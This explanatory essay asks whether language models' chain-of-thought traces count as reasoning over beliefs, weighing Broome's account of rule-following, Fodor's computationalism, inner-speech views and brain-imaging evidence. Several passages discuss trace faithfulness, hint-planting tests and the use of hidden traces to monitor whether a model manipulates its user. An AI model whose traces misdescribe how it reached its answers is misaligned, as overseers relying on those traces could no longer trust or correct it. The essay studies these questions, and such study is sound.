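# Do Chain-of-Thought Traces Count as Reasoning over Beliefs?

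## What are a chain of thought, a belief and the content of a belief?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Many models write out intermediate steps before they give an answer, and researchers call the text of those steps a chain of thought, or a trace. A trace can look much like a person's working on scrap paper, with the facts of the problem first, then some conclusions, then perhaps a check and a change of course. People dispute whether producing a trace amounts to reasoning, partly because they disagree about what reasoning is. The philosopher John Broome has defended the view that reasoning operates on the contents of beliefs and other attitudes, and is not itself a series of sentences. Applying that view to traces requires knowing how models produce them and what philosophers mean by a belief and its content.

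### How a model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the basic training task as learning the probability of each possible next token given the tokens before it:

$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

After "To be or not to", for instance, a trained model might put most of the probability on "be".

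Nearly all leading models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each list. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the numbers for "it" can come to indicate that "it" refers to the class. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations, and they change with every input. The network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while the model is in use. A forward pass is one run through the stack, from the input to a prediction of the next token.

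Each forward pass yields one token. The program appends it to the text and runs the network again on the result, repeating this until the answer is complete. A trace is therefore output when the model writes it and input from then on. The network has a fixed number of layers, and information moves through them in one direction. Attention lets the model use activations from earlier tokens when it processes a new one, but activations from one layer can feed only into the same layer or later ones. The written text is therefore the only route by which information gets from later layers back to earlier ones, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out. For hard enough tasks, the trace has to serve as working memory. Millière and Buckner note that it lets models solve problems that take too many successive steps for a single forward pass.

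When a model's trace is fed back to it as input, nothing marks the text as the model's own. Researchers can stop a model, alter its trace and restart it, and according to Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), the model cannot distinguish the altered trace from the one it wrote.

The objective used to train a language model doesn't fully describe what the model does, and most models are trained further with other objectives. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model only predicts tokens and therefore can't be said to reason. To find out how a network arrives at its predictions, we have to study the trained network.

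### From prompting technique to trained behaviour

Chain-of-thought traces came into wide use in 2022 as a prompting technique. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few solved examples before each question and included the steps of each solution. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The usual format gave only the answer, 11, while the new one also showed that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then given a new problem about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. It answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included steps it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. The method required no retraining. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, it more than doubled the scores of the largest models, while much smaller models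 wrote fluent but illogical steps and gained nothing.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the solved examples were unnecessary. They added "Let's think step by step" to each question instead, and accuracy on MultiArith, an arithmetic test, rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. They first had the model write its steps. Then they pasted those steps back in by hand after the question, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and ran the model again.

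From 2024, developers trained models to write long traces without being prompted to. These are called reasoning models, and the first well-known one was o1, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training adjusts its weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. On the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. OpenAI hid the raw traces from users and showed them a model-written summary instead.

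The Chinese company DeepSeek published much more about its method. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an experiment called R1-Zero, in which the model wrote 16 attempts at each question and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The score gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to format, chiefly whether the steps were between the designated tags. It did not depend on whether the steps were valid. During training, the AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, the traces grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the model increasingly went back over its own work. In one published passage, it stops partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait, wait", returns to the original equation and starts squaring again.

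The rechecking grew under a reward that took no account of it, which is striking but hard to interpret. Such a reward favours any text that makes a right answer more likely, whether or not the text would pass as good reasoning. R1's traces also read like a person's working partly because its developers trained it to write that way. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single trace. For R1, the released model, the developers added examples of conversational, human-like thinking and a reward for keeping to one language, and they found that the language reward made performance slightly worse.

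By the end of 2026, models of this kind were producing new mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, in a single attempt in May. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credited Anthropic's model Claude, while Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge found the proof working with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that allows a computer to check every step. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann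 Hypothesis* (2026). Such a check establishes that the theorem follows, but it doesn't show how the system that helped find the proof got there, and the dispute is about whether that process was reasoning.

### Beliefs, attitudes and contents

Suppose Ana has looked at a timetable and believes that her train leaves at 14:10. The content of her belief is that the train leaves at 14:10. This content determines the conditions under which her belief is true. Believing is one attitude she can take to it, but she can take other attitudes to the same content. If the departure board shows a different time, she may come to doubt that the train leaves at 14:10, and if she is running late, she may fear that it does.

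Sentences also have contents, and different sentences can have the same content. If "The train leaves at 14:10" and "Departure is at ten past two in the afternoon" are said of the same train on the same day, they are either both true or both false, and the same goes for a German translation of either. If Ana believes what one of these sentences expresses, she believes what the others express, even if she knows no German.

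Ana's belief also plays a different role from a sentence. She still has it while she is thinking about lunch, and it affects when she leaves the house. She could act on it without putting it into words, and she could copy out a sentence in a language she cannot read without believing its content. A state of her brain presumably carries the belief's content. In a language model, the natural candidates for such states are the activations. But being caused by something is not enough to give a state content. Millière and Buckner stress that a genuine representation must be able to be incorrect, as Ana's belief is if the railway has changed the timetable. Whether any state of a language model meets that standard, and the higher one for belief, is contested.

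### The train example

Ana's journey takes 95 minutes, and she has a meeting at the station where she arrives, starting at 15:30. She asks a model whether she will be on time. Suppose it writes this trace:

> The train leaves at 14:10 and takes 95 minutes. 95 minutes is 1 h 15 min, so it arrives at 15:25. That is before 15:30. Wait, 95 − 60 is 35, so the journey takes 1 h 35 min. 14:10 plus 1 h 35 min is 15:45. That is too late.

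Its final answer is that she will miss the start.

The trace is invented, but it contains a change of course like the one in DeepSeek's equation. The mistake is in the conversion to 1 h 15 min, which has the train arriving five minutes before the meeting. The correct figure, 1 h 35 min, has it arriving fifteen minutes after the start. If a person had written these lines, we would say that she first believed the train would arrive at 15:25 and then changed her mind. The model, however, can only add tokens, so the wrong arrival time stays in the text, and every later forward pass has both 15:25 and 15:45 in its input. For the answer to be right, something in the processing has to give 15:45 more weight.

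The conversion also shows that it can be hard to tell whether two sentences have the same content. "The journey takes 95 minutes" and "The journey takes 1 h 35 min" are true in exactly the same circumstances, which suggests a single content. Yet someone who has made an arithmetic mistake can accept the first and reject the second, which is why many philosophers divide contents more finely. On this finer view, the corrected conversion is a step to a new content, while on the coarser view it restates what the model already had.

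### Three questions about one trace

People often confuse three questions about a trace like this: whether the system reasons at all, whether the reasoning happens in the written text, and whether the text reports that reasoning accurately.

The correct arrival time does not show that the system reasons. A model might get 15:45 by a procedure that would work equally well for a 97-minute journey, or it might be reproducing a passage about 95-minute journeys that appeared many times in its training data, and the printed words could be identical in both cases. Whether the system reasons also depends on what reasoning requires. Some accounts that Millière and Buckner survey require a thinker who holds beliefs and appreciates how some of them support others, while less demanding ones require only the right kind of computation.

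Even if the system does reason, it may do so somewhere other than in the text. The activations may have fixed 15:45 as the arrival time before the first word of the trace appears, so that the slip and its correction don't affect the answer. Or the network may be unable to add 95 minutes to 14:10 in one pass, and succeed only because later passes can use the "1 h 35 min" in the text. Writing the trace would then be part of how the system reaches the answer. One could still hold that all the reasoning happens in the forward passes and that the text only stores results between them, as a notepad does.

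A trace can contain sound reasoning without being a true report of how the model reached its answer. If Ana had added to her question that she was bound to miss the meeting, and that remark had led the model to its answer, the corrected arithmetic would be sound but would not be why the model answered as it did. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how accurately a trace represents the process behind the answer. One way they test for it is by planting hints in the question.

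Reasoning and reporting it are different things in ordinary life too. When someone does a long multiplication on paper, the digits she writes down are part of the calculation, but they do not describe what is going on in her head. An account she writes the next day may describe the calculation perfectly but contribute nothing to it. The questions are not entirely independent, because a system that does not reason has no reasoning to locate. Its trace can still be faithful or unfaithful to whatever process produced the answer.

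The field's vocabulary makes these distinctions easy to miss. DeepSeek's template for R1-Zero stated that the assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind", then had it print that process between tags, as if the printed text were the thinking itself. Wei and colleagues were more careful. They called the trace a window on the model's behaviour that suggests how it might have reached an answer, but said that a full account of the underlying computation was still lacking and left open whether the network was "reasoning". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also separated the issues when Quanta Magazine asked her what is known. She said that the method improves results, that the text is not necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model, and that much of the text can be removed. Someone who denies that models reason can accept her first point, since it concerns accuracy.

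Which question matters depends on what one wants from a trace. OpenAI hoped to monitor hidden traces for signs that a model was manipulating its user, and wrote that this would work "assuming it is faithful and legible". Such a trace would serve that purpose even if the system didn't meet any philosopher's standard for reasoning. A system could also meet the strictest standard while every trace it printed misdescribed its reasoning.

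## What does it mean to say that reasoning operates on the contents of beliefs?

Suppose you believe that if platypuses lay eggs, they are not mammals. Then you see a platypus lay an egg and come to believe that platypuses lay eggs. Together, the two beliefs cause a third, that platypuses are not mammals. The third belief is false because the first is false, but you seem to have reasoned your way to it. In *Practical Reasoning and Inference* (2013), Broome uses this example to ask what makes such a process reasoning, given that beliefs can cause other beliefs in many ways.

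For Broome, a process in which some beliefs cause another is reasoning when the reasoner derives the new belief's content from the contents of the old ones by following a rule. Suppose one of your beliefs has the content p and another has the content "if p then q". You follow modus ponens, the rule of deriving q from p and "if p then q". You arrive at the content q, and you believe it.

Broome discusses only conscious reasoning, which he says requires you to be conscious of the contents involved. If you bring them to mind by saying sentences to yourself, such as "Platypuses lay eggs", he calls your reasoning explicit, but he doesn't think conscious reasoning has to be explicit. He also expects that unconscious reasoning exists, so his consciousness condition leaves open whether a system without consciousness could reason.

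You don't need to be able to state the rule you follow, just as you can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar. The rule can also be a bad one. Someone who believes that the streets are wet if it has rained, sees wet streets and concludes that it has rained may be following the rule "from q and (if p then q), derive p". She is reasoning, though incorrectly. So a mistake in a trace doesn't prove that the system wasn't reasoning. When the system wrote 95 minutes as 1 h 15 min in the trace about Ana's train, it might have been misapplying a correct rule, correctly applying a wrong one (as if an hour had 80 minutes), or not following a rule at all.

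### Why premises and causes are not enough

One might think that what turns a causal process into reasoning is a further belief, namely that the premises imply the conclusion. Philosophers call this a linking belief. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), showed what goes wrong if the linking belief is just another premise. Achilles has written down two premises from Euclid and a conclusion:

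- (A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to each other.
- (B) Two particular sides of a triangle are each equal to a third thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but challenges Achilles to make it accept Z. Achilles gets it to accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true, and writes C in his notebook. The Tortoise now accepts A, B and C, but asks why it must accept Z without first accepting D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later the notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise still hasn't concluded Z.

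Someone still has to infer Z from the premises, however many the notebook contains, because accepting another sentence is different from drawing the conclusion. Likewise, a model that writes "and this follows from the lines above" adds a line to its trace, but that line does not make the earlier ones into an inference.

One belief can also cause another in a way that doesn't count as reasoning, which philosophers call deviant causation. In *Responses* (2016), Broome imagines that you notice the sun setting behind a tree on a hilltop. Your belief about the sun reminds you of something you had forgotten, that a building once stood there. The first belief caused the second, but you didn't reason from the sunset to the building. Adding a belief that links the two wouldn't remove the problem. Someone could believe two premises, and believe that they imply a conclusion, but come to believe the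 conclusion only because these beliefs reminded her of a teacher who used to assert it.

Broome also wants to explain how reasoning can be something a person does rather than something that happens in her. He thinks a single condition deals with all these problems. The reasoner must be disposed to operate on the contents of her premises, following a rule, and to believe what she derives. This disposition is not a further premise, so it doesn't start a regress. It specifies the route from premises to conclusion, which excludes the memory of the building. And following a rule is something people do. The account therefore depends mostly on what it is to follow a rule.

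### Following a rule

Paul Boghossian, a philosopher who also thinks that reasoning is rule-following, doubts that dispositions can explain it, because a disposition to move from some thoughts to others looks to him like mere causation. Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, answers that the disposition is more complex. On his account, you follow a rule when you act on a disposition both to do a certain thing and to have it seem right to you.

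If someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you say 125, your answer seems right to you relative to the rule of addition, and you recognise that checking could change your mind. If you had been asked to pick a number at random, there would be nothing to check. When Broome says that an answer seems right to you, he partly means that you are disposed to stop regarding it as right if you check it and it no longer seems so. He doesn't mean that you have a particular feeling. You can have this disposition even if you are too confident ever to check.

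Wittgenstein raised the difficulty that if your own dispositions set the standard, then whatever seems right to you is right, and there is no standard. In the 2016 paper, Broome responds by distinguishing what you are disposed to answer on one occasion from what he calls your steady disposition. When you add up a long column of numbers, you may slip, and the wrong total may seem right. But if you did the sum several times, one answer might come up most often and seem right when it did. That answer is correct by your own rule. A pupil who thinks that 1000 + 2 is 1004 may have a steady disposition that departs from arithmetic. If so, he is following a deviant rule, but he can still be reasoning.

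The philosopher Philip Pettit asks how a response seems to you when it seems right, and says it surely doesn't seem to be the response you would give most often. Broome agrees, and says it seems to you to be what addition requires. He adds that your steady disposition determines what addition, as you interpret it, does require. Pettit also suggests that you can intend to follow a rule only if the rule is fairly determinate and readable. Broome replies that you only need some way of picking the rule out, such as the name "addition". For example, people can decide to travel calmly without knowing what calmness will have them do at each point of the journey.

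Boghossian's complaint is harder to answer, because he thinks that a disposition, however complex, doesn't guide anyone. Broome replies that there is nothing else to guide us, since all our behaviour comes from our dispositions and our circumstances. When you sign a letter, processes outside your control determine exactly how your fingers move, yet you are the one who signs. If Broome is right, we can't rule out machine reasoning just because a machine only does what its causes make it do.

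Half of Broome's test for rule-following is easy to apply to a language model, because researchers can run the model on the same question many times and see whether one answer dominates. But a dominant answer doesn't show that the model is following a rule. A person who picks numbers at random might say 7 more often than anything else without following a rule that makes 7 correct. The other half of the test is whether the answer seems right to the system, which requires at least that the system treats the answer as open to correction.

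In *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, Hlobil argues against explaining inference in terms of what seems right. There is something self-defeating about saying, "It rained last night, so the streets are wet, but that's a bad inference." Hlobil holds that it is either impossible or seriously irrational to draw an inference while judging it to be bad, and that any account of inference should explain why.

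Hlobil thinks Broome's account can't do this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length seem unequal even to people who know they are equal, and those people are not irrational. It is also not irrational to have a disposition one disapproves of. Combining the disposition with the seeming doesn't help, because someone could be disposed to sigh when depressed, and the sighing could seem right to her even though she believed it wasn't. Hlobil replies that if Broome instead treats seeming right as a kind of belief, Broome must show how to avoid the regress.

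Broome's 2016 paper answers other critics, but it suggests a reply. In that paper, an answer seems right to you only if you think that there is a right answer and that you have it. Someone who knows about the illusion doesn't think that "unequal" is the right answer, so her case is different. And if the belief is an aspect of the disposition to reason, the Tortoise can't write it down as another premise.

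This leaves a gap, however, because an act can seem right relative to a rule that you think is silly. Broome's example is a pedestrian who avoids stepping on the lines in the pavement and chides herself for doing it. She is not irrational in the way that Hlobil's speaker is, but believing something because of a rule that one judges to be bad does seem irrational. Broome plausibly says that believing the conclusion endorses the rule particularly strongly, but Hlobil asks why that endorsement should conflict with the judgement that the rule is bad. He has no explanation himself, and he finds the same gap in Boghossian's and Crispin Wright's accounts. His argument gives good reason to think Broome's account incomplete, but weaker reason to think it false.

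### Why the rules apply to pairs

People also reason to intentions, and then the contents alone are not enough to explain the conclusion. Suppose you intend to attend a conference, and you learn that you can't attend unless you register in advance. You form the intention to register. If you had predicted that you would attend, rather than intended to, the same information might have led you only to predict that you would register. The contents are the same in both cases, but the conclusions are different attitudes.

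Broome therefore thinks the rules of reasoning apply to pairs of a content and a type of attitude, which he calls marked contents. In the conference example, you start with the intention ⟨I shall attend; intention⟩ and the belief ⟨I shall attend only if I register early; belief⟩. From these you derive ⟨I shall register early; intention⟩.

Modus ponens, stated accurately, is the rule "from ⟨p; belief⟩ and ⟨if p then q; belief⟩, derive ⟨q; belief⟩".

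The mark is often invisible in English. "I will attend the conference" can express an intention or a prediction. A trace can be ambiguous in the same way. "I will check the conversion" may express a plan that controls what comes next, or it may only be a likely sentence at that point in a worked solution.

Broome's best argument against Pettit on linking beliefs also draws on intentions. Pettit holds that reasoning requires, and is controlled by, a linking belief about how the premises bear on the conclusion. Broome accepts that when we reason from beliefs to a belief, our disposition to do so may amount to an implicit linking belief. But he denies that this belief is what makes the process reasoning, just as having two legs is not what gives people the right to vote, even though being human is essential to that right and humans are bipeds.

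Suppose you intend to raise money for famine relief, believe that running a sponsored marathon is the best way to do it, and so intend to run one. A linking belief would say that if you raise the money, and a marathon is the best means, then you run a marathon. You may well not believe this, since you know that you don't always take the best means to your ends. Even if you did believe it, it could lead you to predict that you will run just as easily as to intend to run. You might instead believe that rationality requires you to have the intention, but children reason from ends to means before they have the concept of rationality. These objections to the linking belief look decisive for intentions. The two philosophers are closer on beliefs, since they agree that the linking belief is present and disagree about whether it is what leads you to the conclusion.

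### A formal version

Dietrich and Staras (2022), in *Reasoning in attitudes*, turn Broome's account into a small mathematical model. Let $M$ be the set of all possible attitudes, each of them a pair of a content and a type. The attitudes you actually have form a subset $C \subseteq M$, your "constitution". A reasoning rule is a pair $(P, k)$, where $P \subseteq M$ is a set of premise-attitudes and $k \in M$ is a conclusion-attitude. The rule turns $C$ into

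$$C^+ = \begin{cases} C \cup \{k\} & \text{if } P \subseteq C \text{ and } k \notin C \\ C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When you apply a rule, you acquire its conclusion-attitude if you have all the premise-attitudes and lack the conclusion-attitude. Otherwise nothing changes. Your rules together make up your reasoning system, $S$. A constitution is reachable from $C$ if you can get to it by applying rules from $S$ one after another, in a finite number of steps.

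For instance, Ana starts with the belief $a$, that her train leaves at 14:10, and the belief $b$, that the journey takes 95 minutes. The rule $(\{b\}, c)$ gives her the belief $c$, that the journey takes 1 h 35 min. The rule $(\{a, c\}, d)$ then gives her $d$, that the train arrives at 15:45. The constitution $\{a, b, c, d\}$ is reachable from $\{a, b\}$ in two steps.

The first of these steps exists only if contents are finely divided. If "95 minutes" and "1 h 35 min" express the same content, then $b$ and $c$ are the same belief, and the rule never applies. Dietrich and Staras allow either choice, since one can model propositions as sentences of a formal language or as sets of possible worlds. Broome's description of modus ponens also seems to need finely divided contents, because it refers to the "if" part of a conditional, and a set of possible worlds has no such part.

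Rules in the model only add attitudes. If Ana first slips and believes that she will arrive at 15:25, that belief stays in her constitution when she adds the belief that she will arrive at 15:45, much as the wrong time stays in the text of a trace. Real reasoners also give up beliefs, and Drucker (2021), in *Reasoning Beyond Belief (Acquisition)*, argues against Broome that giving up a belief can itself be the result of reasoning.

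The model also doesn't specify what it takes to follow a rule. If $P$ contains the belief about the sunset and $k$ is the belief about the building, the pair has the form of a reasoning rule. Dietrich and Staras point out that their machinery can represent any transformation of attitudes, and they rely on Broome's philosophical account to say which ones are reasoning. So showing that a system's transitions fit a set of rules isn't enough to show that the system reasons by them.

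Much of their paper is about choice. You intend to visit Venice, and you believe that a boat and a train are the only ways to get there and are equally good. You can reason to the intention to take the boat or the intention to take the train, but nothing in the simple model stops you from applying both rules and ending up with both intentions. They consider one solution in which you reason only as far as the intention to take one or the other, and a psychological process that isn't reasoning settles which. Neither specific intention follows from your premises, so reasoning can't just be working out what your attitudes entail.

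### Form and meaning

Broome describes the reasoner's operation as computational, but clarifies that it is an operation on meanings, not on the symbols that represent them. He needs to clarify this because a computer operates on symbols according to their form.

Suppose a program has two strings in its memory, "E" and "E → N". It looks for a string with an arrow, checks whether the part to the left of the arrow is also in memory on its own, and if so adds the part to the right. It therefore adds "N", and would do so whatever the letters meant. Now suppose "E" means that platypuses lay eggs, "N" means that they are not mammals, and the arrow means "if … then". The program's step then conforms to modus ponens. Whenever the strings it starts with are true, the string it adds is true too, even though the program responds only to the strings' shapes and not to their meanings.

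The philosopher Jerry Fodor built a theory of the mind on this possibility. He set it out in a 1980 paper, *Methodological Solipsism*, which Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*. On his view, to think that Marvin is melancholy is to stand in some relation to a mental representation with that content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the general form. For belief, it comes to this:

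> X believes that p if and only if there is a mental representation S such that X stands in the belief relation to S, and S means that p.

Believing that p and hoping that p are different relations to representations with the same meaning. That meaning is the content of both states, while the relation determines whether the attitude is belief or hope. Content and attitude are the two parts of Broome's marked contents.

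Fodor added that mental processes are computational, which means that they have access only to the formal properties of representations. It follows that two of a person's beliefs can differ in content only if the representations differ in form, and that whether a belief is true makes no difference to the process. Fodor's example is a program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd that moved blocks on command and answered questions about them. The blocks did not exist, so everything the program "believed" about its surroundings was false, but it ran exactly as it would have if they had existed.

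Such a theory raises the question of what role content plays. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, discusses Stephen Stich's puzzle about how Fodor can say both that content matters to psychology and that only non-semantic properties drive mental processes. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, ask whether formal processes could track content if content is a relation between a symbol and the world. A programmer makes the formal processes in an ordinary computer track content, but in a brain or a trained network, evolution or learning would have to do this.

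According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor held that meaning helps determine which computational state a system is in but doesn't influence how the system moves from one state to the next. Other philosophers think that computation can be sensitive to meaning itself. Broome's account doesn't depend on how this ongoing dispute is resolved, because he is describing the rule that a reasoner follows, while Fodor is describing machinery that could make it possible to follow such a rule. Broome grants that processes below the level of the person underlie everything we do.

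If we combine the two views in this way, saying that reasoning operates on contents means that the transitions follow a rule about contents, and that the system keeps following this rule when the form changes but the content stays the same. It does not mean that meanings themselves act on neurons.

### Activations, words or both

On Fodor's theory, human minds work by formal operations, so the objection that a language model merely manipulates numbers isn't enough to show that it doesn't reason. The harder questions are whether any of the model's states have contents, and whether its operations respect those contents. The answers may depend on which states we take to be the symbols.

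Suppose the representations that carry the contents of beliefs are the words of the trace. These words have meanings in English, whatever happens inside the model. But belief also requires some relation between the system and the representation, and that relation can't simply be that the words appear in the trace, because "It arrives at 15:25" remains there even after the model rejects it in favor of a different time. If the system believes one arrival time and not the other, the difference must lie in how later forward passes use the two sentences.

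The symbols could instead be patterns of activations, which the sentences of the trace express more or less well. The patterns wouldn't need to look like sentences. Fodor allowed for formal operations on representations with no obvious syntax, and gave rotating a mental image as an example. But the transitions between patterns would need to follow the content. If Ana wrote "an hour and thirty-five minutes" instead of "95 minutes", or asked in German, the system should still arrive at 15:45. If she changed 95 to 97, it should arrive at 15:47. A system that was reproducing a familiar passage about 95-minute journeys might pass the first test and fail the second.

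A step could also begin in the activations, pass through the printed words "1 h 35 min" and end in the activations of later passes. Broome's account allows for this. In his example of adding up the long column of numbers, the reasoner can use a pencil and paper, or even a calculator. She follows the rule of addition partly by means of the marks on the paper. Similarly, a system could reason with the help of a trace even though no series of sentences is itself the reasoning. It would still need the disposition Broome describes, which includes being ready to give up an answer when a check contradicts it. The "Wait" in Ana's trace looks like a check of this kind. To test whether it is one, we could plant other errors in the trace and see whether the model's rechecking catches them and changes its answer.

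## Do people reason in words?

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates describes thinking as a conversation that the soul has with itself. Philosophers and psychologists use the term "inner speech" for the something like a voice that many people hear in their heads when they plan a day or add up a bill. If Socrates is right, then some series of sentences are reasoning, contrary to Broome's view, and a language model that writes sentences to itself is at least doing the kind of thing that can be reasoning.

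The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) lists three ways inner speech might relate to thought: it might express a thought, help someone to think, or itself be a thought. For example, Ana might say to herself "ninety-five minutes is an hour and thirty-five" while working out her arrival time. She may have already done the conversion, so that the sentence only puts the result into words. The sentence may keep the result in her memory while she adds it to 14:10. Or saying the sentence to herself may itself be the act of judging that the journey takes that long. All three could be true on different occasions. Only the last conflicts with Broome, who accepts that people bring contents to mind by saying sentences to themselves.

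### Thinking out loud

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, attacked the doctrine that each of us leads a public life in the body and a private one in the mind, and that words like "believing" and "guessing" refer to hidden episodes in the private one. He thought the doctrine rested on a category mistake. A visitor makes this kind of mistake by asking where the university is after seeing Oxford's colleges, libraries and laboratories, because the university is just the way those things fit together. A newcomer to cricket makes it by looking for the player responsible for team spirit, because a player shows team spirit by bowling keenly, not by doing something in addition to bowling.

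On this view, Ana may work out the sum aloud and carefully without a separate, silent act of thinking behind her words. Her thinking would consist in how she speaks, including her readiness to stop and correct herself. Ryle still accepted that people have inner lives. *Gilbert Ryle's Secret Grotto* (2007) collects passages in which he accepts silent monologues and tunes in the head, and he held that we often learn what we think by eavesdropping on those monologues. He objected to treating the mind as a place where such things happen, and The Philosophers' Magazine quotes his advice to give up the phrase "in the mind" altogether.

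Wittgenstein similarly held, according to *Wittgenstein and Sellars on Thinking*, that meaningful speech differs from parroting in how and when someone uses the words, not in a process that accompanies them. We can therefore imagine people who only ever think out loud. This view doesn't make every fluent trace a piece of thinking, even if a model writing one might seem to be such a person. A parrot could produce the words "so it arrives at 15:25", so whether they are a thought would depend on what the system goes on to do with them.

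Wilfrid Sellars also gave speech a central place in his account of thought. He distinguished using words to tell somebody something from spontaneous "thinking-out-loud". He imagined ancestors who could talk but had no concept of a thought, until one of them explained people's intelligent but silent behaviour by supposing that something like speech went on inside them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* compares this to physicists positing particles too small to see. But Sellars considered these inner episodes "verbal" only by analogy. *On Sellars' Linguistic Theory of Conceptual Activity* (Marras 2020) explains that Sellars thought we understand what thoughts are by way of speech, but accepted that thoughts cause the speech that expresses them. His theory is therefore compatible with the view that no series of English sentences is reasoning.

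Christopher Gauker has developed some of Sellars's remarks into the more radical view that all conceptual thought is inner speech. For Gauker, the words of a natural language literally occur in the brain as neural events. He thinks the voice we seem to hear is a separate image of those words, which is partly false because neural events make no sound. Rosenthal defends the opposite, commonsense view that thinking comes before speech, often happens without it, and is more basic.

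Peter Carruthers once argued that thought itself occurs in inner speech. He now holds that judgements and decisions are always unconscious, and that inner speech gives us only indirect evidence of them, which we have to interpret and can get wrong. He also accepts that we can't discover the format of our thoughts by introspection. Ana knows that an English sentence ran through her head, but a symbol in a mental language of the kind Fodor proposed might have carried its meaning, with the English supplying only the sound. So the experience of a voice in the head is weak evidence that we reason in words.

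A better argument starts from what inner speech does. In an example from Keith Frankish, someone wondering whether to go to a party with colleagues asks herself, "What will it be like?" Memories of earlier parties come back automatically, and she says to herself that Henry will probably be there. This sets off another automatic process, which weighs up an evening with Henry, and she decides to stay at home. Frankish concludes that her sentences are part of her thinking, because they break the problem into pieces that automatic processes can handle.

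The fact that sentences are indispensable to reasoning doesn't show that they are part of it. The philosopher Wade Munroe has argued that someone who carries a six in mental arithmetic may have to keep repeating the sound "six", since on one standard theory working memory stores only sensory images, and then interpret the sound to get the number back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he takes the sound to be essential to the process without inferring that it is part of it. A trace could be essential to a model's answer in the same way, if later forward passes have to interpret the text that earlier ones produced.

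### Evidence from brain scans and aphasia

If people reason in words, the parts of the brain that handle words and grammar should be more active when reasoning gets harder, and people who have lost the ability to use grammar should reason badly. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*.

For the first, they scanned 29 healthy adults, all native English speakers, using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. They found each person's language network by comparing brain activity when the person read sentences with activity when they read lists of nonwords. Different subsets of the group then did three reasoning tasks.

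In the inductive task, participants saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7], and had to work out the rule over eight problems. The researchers then revealed the rule and had them apply it to two more lists. In the syllogistic task, participants judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises, the first of which was a conditional such as "If the block is large, then it is not yellow." The easier problems used modus ponens, and the harder ones used modus tollens, where the block being yellow implies that it is not large. Half of the problems replaced the key words with nonwords such as "tep". In the matrix task, participants looked for the odd one out among four geometric patterns.

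For each task, the researchers subtracted the language network's response in an easier condition from its response in a harder one. The differences below are in percentage points of signal change.

| Task | Participants | Contrast | Difference in the language network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 29 | Sentences minus nonwords | 1.55 (p < 0.0001) |
| Inductive | 17 | Finding a rule minus applying it | 0.26 (p = 0.02) |
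| Syllogistic | 23 | Modus tollens minus modus ponens | −0.04 (p = 0.71) |
| Matrix | 17 | Hard patterns minus easy patterns | 0.15 (p = 0.12) |

Only the inductive task produced a statistically reliable difference, and it was small. The network responded no more to searching for a rule than to reading nonwords.

Subtracting the response to easy syllogisms from the response to hard ones removes anything that language contributes equally to both. The language network responded strongly to both kinds, but it responded about as strongly to ordinary sentences of similar length with no logical content, which suggests that it was involved in reading the problems and not in solving them. Other areas did respond to difficulty. The inductive and matrix tasks engaged the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that are active in many kinds of demanding task. The syllogisms did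 not engage that network, but harder ones produced more activity in several other frontal and parietal areas.

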